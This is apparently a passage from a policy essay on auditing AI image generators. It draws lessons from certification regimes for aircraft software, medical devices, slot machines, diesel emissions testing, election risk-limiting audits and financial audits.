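X chose its own auditor and developed the benchmarks for the audit. Companies that make aircraft, medical devices or gambling machines have less freedom, because a regulator decides what they must prove and can keep a product out of use. People who design AI audits often borrow from older industries. For example, Stelling and colleagues scored AI companies' safety frameworks using criteria from aviation and nuclear power, and Brundage and colleagues drew on the rules of financial auditing.

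Other researchers give reasons to doubt such borrowing. Mökander and colleagues warn that AI changes faster than fixed rules. Raji and colleagues think the features of a regime may interact, in which case a rule that works in one industry may fail when copied without the rest of its regime. The older regimes have also let through some disastrous products, and their weaknesses would be easy to copy.

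### Aircraft software

Most developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, an industry standard that regulators in the US and Europe accept. It consists of objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that the developer has met them, according to *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European regulator EASA. The amount of checking depends on how much harm a fault could do. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes five levels, from A, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft and kill several people, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety.

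The central method is tracing. If a warning light must come on within one second of a sensor failing, the developer has to link that requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can also follow the links backwards to find code that no requirement called for. If the developer later changes the requirement, the links show which code and tests to redo.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) mostly sees the developer's own records when it checks aircraft software. Under its guidance *AC 20-115D* (2017), developers should meet every objective for their software's level and submit specified evidence, but the FAA can choose not to join the liaison that normally accompanies the work. A pass means that the developer followed the process and the software meets its requirements, though the requirements themselves may still be dangerous.

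That happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. A system called MCAS could automatically push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people, and the aircraft, grounded in March 2019, was still grounded 18 months later when a US House committee published its final report, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, complained that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe".

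The FAA had delegated part of the certification work to Boeing employees who served as authorised representatives. In its preliminary findings, the House Transportation Committee (2020) described their conflicts of interest as inherent. In 2016, one representative raised concerns within Boeing about MCAS, including that it might activate repeatedly, but did not pass them on to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler. The committee also found that Boeing failed to class MCAS as safety-critical and played down its novelty to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training, as Good Morning America reported.

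The House Transportation Committee blamed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on both Boeing and its regulator, the FAA. Its report cited Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (quoted in the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Before the aircraft could return to service, the FAA required MCAS, its flight-control software, to take data from two sensors (Claims Journal, *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes*, 2020).

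Nobody could write a full specification for an image generator, because nobody can list every acceptable picture of "a family". But a developer can write requirements for the software around the model, such as "Every picture passes through the image filter before the user sees it", and link each one to code and tests. An auditor could use those links to check whether some route, like the API or a new editing tool, bypasses the filter.

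Image companies could also copy the levels, so that a tool that edits photographs of real people would get more checks than one that draws wallpaper patterns. The MCAS case is a reason not to let the company choose the level, since a low one saves it time and money. It also shows a danger in relying on internal auditors, even ones with a regulator's authority. Staff who find a serious fault need to be able to report it directly to the regulator, with protection from their employer if they do.

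### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* names the three main routes. In 510(k) clearance, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. De novo authorisation is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is the most demanding route and is for the riskiest devices. FDA reviewers mainly study the company's application and test results. A pass allows the company to sell the device for a stated use, and the company remains responsible if the device later harms patients.

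A significant change normally needs a new application, which is awkward for AI software because developers may want to retrain it every few months. The FDA therefore lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its first application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the changes described in it don't need a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The FDA issued the current version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

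A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: the changes the company intends to make, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. An image company could agree a similar plan with its auditor:

1. *Changes.* The company may reduce the number of denoising steps from 20 to no fewer than 10, and may add terms to its prompt filter.
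2. *Validation.* Before each change, the auditor runs 3,000 unpublished requests through the new version. The change goes ahead only if no forbidden image gets through and the filters block fewer than 2% of a separate set of harmless requests.
3. *Effects.* The company explains what could go wrong, such as the image filter becoming less accurate on rougher pictures, and how it would restore the old version.

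If the test found no failures, the rule of three would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 on requests of that kind. Anyone monitoring the service could also use the plan to check which versions to accept as genuine. The plan would not cover adding a tool for editing uploaded photographs, so the company would need a new audit before launching one. X would have needed such an audit before it built Grok's image editor into the network.

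The comparison is weaker in two respects. Whether a patient has a tumour is a question with a right answer, which doctors can often establish later, whereas people may disagree about whether a picture is demeaning. The FDA can also keep a tumour-detection device off the market, but companies don't generally need permission to release an image generator, so the duty to follow a plan would have to come from a contract or a new law.

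The best-known failure of medical software involved the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died, between 1985 and 1987. The manufacturer had reused software from earlier machines but removed the hardware locks that had prevented overdoses when the software failed. An image model could fail in the same way if it passed an audit behind a good filter and another company then used it in an app without one. A change plan should therefore cover both the model and the system around it.

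### Gambling machines

A laboratory that tests a slot machine sees much more than most auditors of image generators do. In *Getting Started*, the testing company Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) asks manufacturers for the complete source code, the finished program files, the payout calculations, and a program for testing the random number generator. According to GLI (2016), the laboratory reads the random number generator's source code, tests its output statistically, and verifies the software. The laboratory's conclusion applies only to the random number generator identified in the final report.

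The laboratory then calculates a hash of the approved software. Any change to the software produces a different hash, so an inspector on the casino floor can compare hashes to check that the installed version is the approved one, as GLI's *Gaming Authentication Terminal* (2023) describes. The inspector doesn't have to reread the code or play thousands of games. Checking many machines is slow, however, and GLI sells its authentication terminal as a remedy.

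Inspectors also need to know which hash to look for. A single submission may go through two or more versions, according to NIGC's *IT-112 System Verification and Authentication Participant Guide* (2018), training material from the US regulator of tribal casinos. US voting machines get a similar check. The test laboratory lists the files and their hashes, and the federal Election Assistance Commission shares the list on request, according to SLI Compliance's *Voting Systems vs. Slot Machines* (2018).

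Ontario's gambling regulator, AGCO, goes further in *Verification of Critical Game Software*, which requires critical software that fails the check to stop safely and notify the operator. The machine must also record every result in a report that the regulator can read and nobody can alter.

The rules on changes are more flexible. Under AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs*, the regulator decides case by case whether a change to an important part of the software needs a new independent review of the source code. The reviewer can be an accredited laboratory or someone the supplier authorises who was not directly involved in developing the machine. The second option could create the same kind of conflict of interest that Boeing's authorised representatives had. The supplier and the casino have a strong reason to report faults because they depend on their licences.

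Inspectors can also compromise the software they check. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, an engineer who examined machine software for Nevada's Gaming Control Board, secretly altered some slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a certain sequence. A hash check is reliable only if someone other than the inspector can confirm that the approved list and the checking tool have not been tampered with.

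Hash checks are easy to adopt for image models that people download. A sharing platform could publish the hash of the audited weights, and anyone could check their copy against it in minutes. But even a harmless conversion to another file format would change the hash, so a mismatch shows only that the file is different, not that it is worse.

A hosted service is harder to check because the auditor can't open the machine, and would have to get the hash by visiting the data centre or from a secure enclave. Companies may also update a blocklist every day, so they would need a quick way to add new hashes to the approved list, such as a change plan.

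Ontario's rules give SHA-1 as an example of an acceptable hash method, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest supplier could in principle prepare a good version and a bad version with the same hash, so an image company should use a newer method.

The laboratory's other methods are harder to apply to image generators. A reviewer can read the source code of a random number generator line by line, but can't read a model's billions of weights that way. The laboratory can also test the machine's output against the known probability of each reel position, but there is no equivalent standard for how often a generated image of a lawyer should show a woman.

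### Vehicle emissions

Before Volkswagen's deception came to light, regulators tested diesel cars mainly in laboratories. A pass meant that the car had met the emissions limit during a standard test, and manufacturers knew the test procedure in advance. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The car then turned its emission controls fully on. In normal driving, it emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

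Volkswagen's deception affected about 482,000 US cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*. In November 2015 the EPA accused the company of using a second defeat device in larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit (ScienceBlog's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Additional Clean Air Act Violations* (2015) reproduces the notice). Regulators normally certify each model year separately, but the software could detect the laboratory test each time it was repeated.

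Outsiders exposed the problem by testing the cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. The BMW result made it harder to argue that the test equipment was faulty or that no diesel could meet the limit outside a laboratory.

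Tests on three cars could not show how many others had the same fault or why the emissions were high, but they gave regulators a reason to investigate. The EPA and its Californian counterpart, CARB, demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using defeat devices, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The EPA then announced, in a letter to manufacturers published in The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015), that it was adding tests designed to look for such software. Volkswagen was held responsible for the cars that had wrongly passed, and in 2016 it agreed to a US settlement worth up to $14.7 billion.

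An image auditor can copy the road test by using ordinary customer accounts, which the methods for catching substituted models also require. The auditor can keep the prompts secret, vary them between audits, and include tests that the company doesn't expect. The auditor can also test a second company's generator for comparison, like the BMW in the road test. If both generators receive the same prompts through the same kinds of account and only one fails, the company that makes it can't easily blame the prompts.

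The researchers in West Virginia could test a car for weeks while its software stayed the same, but a company can change a hosted generator between two requests or send different users to different versions. The auditor should therefore send the official and customer requests over the same period, in mixed order. Emissions also have a physical unit and a legal limit, so it was clear that 40 times the limit was too much.

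Software that behaves differently in a test than in normal use may still be legal. In July 2026 an English court ruled on the claims against Ford in a group case that covered 1.6 million claims against several manufacturers. The court decided that a device counts as a defeat device only if it senses the test and someone intended the emission controls to work differently as a result, according to Maitland Chambers' *Ford Motor Company wins in ‘behemoth’ multibillion-pound diesel emissions litigation* (2026), a note from the chambers of one of Ford's barristers. The court found no unlawful defeat device in the Ford vehicles at issue.

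An auditor who found that customers saw more forbidden images than the official account did would face the same problem, because the company might be cheating or might be testing a new version on some customers. Proving intent would probably require internal records. Lawmakers could avoid the question by setting a limit that applies in ordinary use, regardless of the company's intent. The EU took this approach to cars when it added road tests to its approval process in 2017.

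### Elections

Election officials can check a result without trusting the software that produced it. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result and keep sampling until they have strong enough evidence that the reported outcome is correct or have counted every ballot by hand. The result of a full hand count replaces the reported one.

*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a risk limit of 10%, if the wrong candidate won the machine count, the audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting the result, whether the cause was a bug, a mistake or fraud. This doesn't mean that there is a 10% chance that the wrong candidate won.

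In one example, voters cast 10,000 ballots, and the machines report 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. The margin is 500 votes, or 5% of the ballots. Misreading one ballot can add at most two votes to that margin, by giving the winner a vote that belongs to the runner-up. If the reported winner didn't win, the machines must therefore have misread at least 250 ballots, or 2.5% of the total.

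The chance that a random sample of *n* ballots contains none of those 250 is at most

(1 − 0.025)ⁿ

This falls below 10% at 91 ballots. Lindeman and Stark use a slightly stricter rule, which leaves room for the officials to find a few errors and continue:

ballots to check = 4.8 / margin = 4.8 / 0.05 = 96

If all 96 ballots match the machine's readings, the officials can stop. If they find one ballot on which the machine gave the winner one extra vote, they have to check 124 in total. A two-vote error raises the total to 236, because such errors should be very rare in a machine that works properly.

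The number of ballots to check hardly depends on the size of the election. In California in 2008, Barack Obama reportedly received 61.1% of the votes on 13.7 million ballots. Lindeman and Stark calculate that officials could have confirmed this result by checking roughly 97 ballots, using another version of the method that needs only the reported vote shares. A closer contest requires far more, with an expected 3,860 ballots if the winner had 52%.

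Observers have to be able to see that the sample is fair. In an audit of two election contests in Merced, California, in 2011, each of the four people present supplied two digits of the number that determined which ballots to check, so no one person could control the choice. The officials compared 198 of the 7,120 ballots with readings made by separate software, and all 198 matched.

The method also still works when the software changes. An auditor of an aircraft or a slot machine has to ask whether a new version is still safe, while election officials check the outcome of every election. Lindeman and Stark want voting systems in which an undetected software fault can't cause an undetectable error in the result. Paper ballots make this possible because voters can check them before casting them.

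The calculation is worthless without trustworthy paper records. Officials must be able to show that nobody added, lost or altered ballots, and Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit might otherwise be "mere theater". *Risk-Limiting Audits*, Fryklund's guide for election observers, also requires a complete chain of custody. Sarasota County in Florida had no such paper records in 2006, when its touchscreen machines recorded no vote in a congressional race on about 18,000 ballots. The winner led by 369 votes across the district. Nobody could tell from the machines' own records whether those voters had skipped the race or the machines had lost their votes.

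The word "audit" in "risk-limiting audit" may be misleading. Wisconsin Election Integrity's *An Illustrated Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* points out that election officials do these audits themselves before they certify the result, whereas auditors in other fields are independent and arrive after the work is finished. The group would have preferred a name such as "risk-limiting verification". Officials answer for a wrong result, but the public doesn't have to trust them completely, because observers can watch the sample being drawn and repeat the arithmetic.

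An auditor could sample from a log of the pictures an image generator made last month and use the same mathematics to calculate a bound on that month's failures. The bound would not cover future pictures, because there is no fixed set of them to sample. To copy the Merced draw, the auditor, the company and a critic could each supply part of the random number that selects the pictures.

The sample would have to be much larger, though. Suppose a service made 10 million pictures last month and the standard allows at most 100 forbidden ones. If the service broke that limit, the auditor would need to check about 230,000 pictures, compared with 96 ballots, to have a 90% chance of including a forbidden one. Election errors matter only if there are enough of them to change the winner, which makes them fairly easy to find, whereas even one forbidden picture can cause serious harm.

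A bigger problem is that the company's own software creates the log, and the company could delete the worst pictures before the auditor arrives. Signed, numbered receipts given to users with each picture might provide a partial check. An auditor could ask volunteers for their receipts and look for gaps in the log, but people who make illegal pictures are unlikely to volunteer. The audit also couldn't undo the harm, unlike a full hand count, which puts the right candidate in office.

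### Financial audits

Audits of company accounts are closer to the kind of audit that outsiders want for AI companies. An independent firm examines internal records, gives an opinion that the public can read, and may have to pay damages if it was negligent. A public board checks the auditors' work.

Under PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), the general US standard, auditors give an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fairly presented in all important respects under the accounting rules. They must obtain "reasonable assurance", meaning a high level of assurance but not certainty. They may not assume either that managers are honest or that they are dishonest. On this point the standard is stricter than the two lower assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI.

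A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or resign. A similar rule for image generators would stop a company from refusing access to its logs and still advertising a clean audit. Financial audits also happen every year, because last year's opinion doesn't cover this year's figures. Yearly audits would be too infrequent for an image generator, which may change every week, unless a change plan covered the months between audits.

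The US created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of companies such as Enron. It inspects audit firms annually if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The firms can't influence which audits the inspectors review.

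The most closely watched figure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough suitable evidence to support its opinion. Across all inspected firms, it was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The table shows the percentages for the six largest firms. The 2025 results come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

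| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21 | 14 | 5 |
| EY | 37 | 28 | 5 |
| KPMG | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| PwC | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| BDO | 86 | 60 | 34 |
| Grant Thornton | 54 | 48 | 33 |

The PCAOB selects most of the audits it inspects because they are risky, so these are not failure rates for all audits. A deficiency also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected at these firms in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. This is only partly reassuring, because somebody has to find an error before a company can correct it, and an audit with too little evidence is less likely to find it.

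The sharp improvement in 2025 is itself disputed. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the chance that random variation explains the four largest firms' fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. Based on earlier trends, he would have expected 14% or 17%.

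Kramer suspects that the board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) above it, removed some of the inspectors' findings, though he acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. The calculation rules out luck, but it can't distinguish better audits from more lenient inspections or a different choice of audits to inspect.

An inspector of auditors needs independence as much as the auditors do, and there are reasons to worry that the PCAOB may be too lenient. The SEC has removed four of the board's five members and cut its budget, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. In September 2026 the board voted to relax its quality control standard for audit firms, according to *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard* (Cohn, 2026).

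Courts offer a second way to hold auditors to account, but it is slow and uncertain. NMC Health, a hospital company once worth about £8.6 billion, collapsed in 2020 after billions in hidden debt came to light. Its administrators sued EY for more than £2 billion for failing to spot the fraud. After a long trial, the two sides settled for £105.5 million before the judge had ruled on whether EY was negligent (Bubb Humfryes, *NMC Health v EY*, 2026). About £70 million of that went to the investors who had funded the lawsuit.

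Even a successful claim may recover little. In another English case in 2026, the accounting firm Crowe had negligently audited a wine investment fund for seven years without detecting a Ponzi-style fraud. The fund had raised about £4.24 million, and the court awarded just over £100,000, according to Solicitors Journal's *Wine Enterprise Investment Scheme v Crowe UK* (2026). One difficulty was that only the fraudulent directors could have received the auditor's warning. The same difficulty could arise if an image generator's auditor reported only to the company's managers, which is a good argument for sending serious findings to a regulator too.

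Lawmakers could, with few changes, set up a similar inspection board for audits of image generators. It could choose some audits at random and others by risk, then check whether the auditor's prompts, images, labels and records supported the finding. These files are easy to keep and re-examine, except for images that are illegal to possess. Such a board might have caught more of the faulty audits under New York City's hiring law. It could also copy the PCAOB's rule that criticisms of a firm's quality control stay private for 12 months and are published if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. The PCAOB published parts of two reports under this rule in September 2026 (PCAOB (2026)).

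The board would first need standards to inspect against. Accountants have detailed rules on how to record a sale, while auditors of image generators don't yet agree on how many images to make or what to compare them with. A financial auditor can also ask a bank to confirm how much money a company holds there. The closest equivalents for an image auditor are the generator's customers and cloud provider, and neither has a complete record of what the generator produced.

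Liability rules would need more adaptation. A financial auditor's contract is with the company, and English courts restrict claims by shareholders and others who relied on the audit. A woman whose photograph a generator has altered has no contract with the auditor and may never have heard of the audit. Unless lawmakers gave people like her a right to sue, a careless auditor might be liable only to the company that paid for the report.
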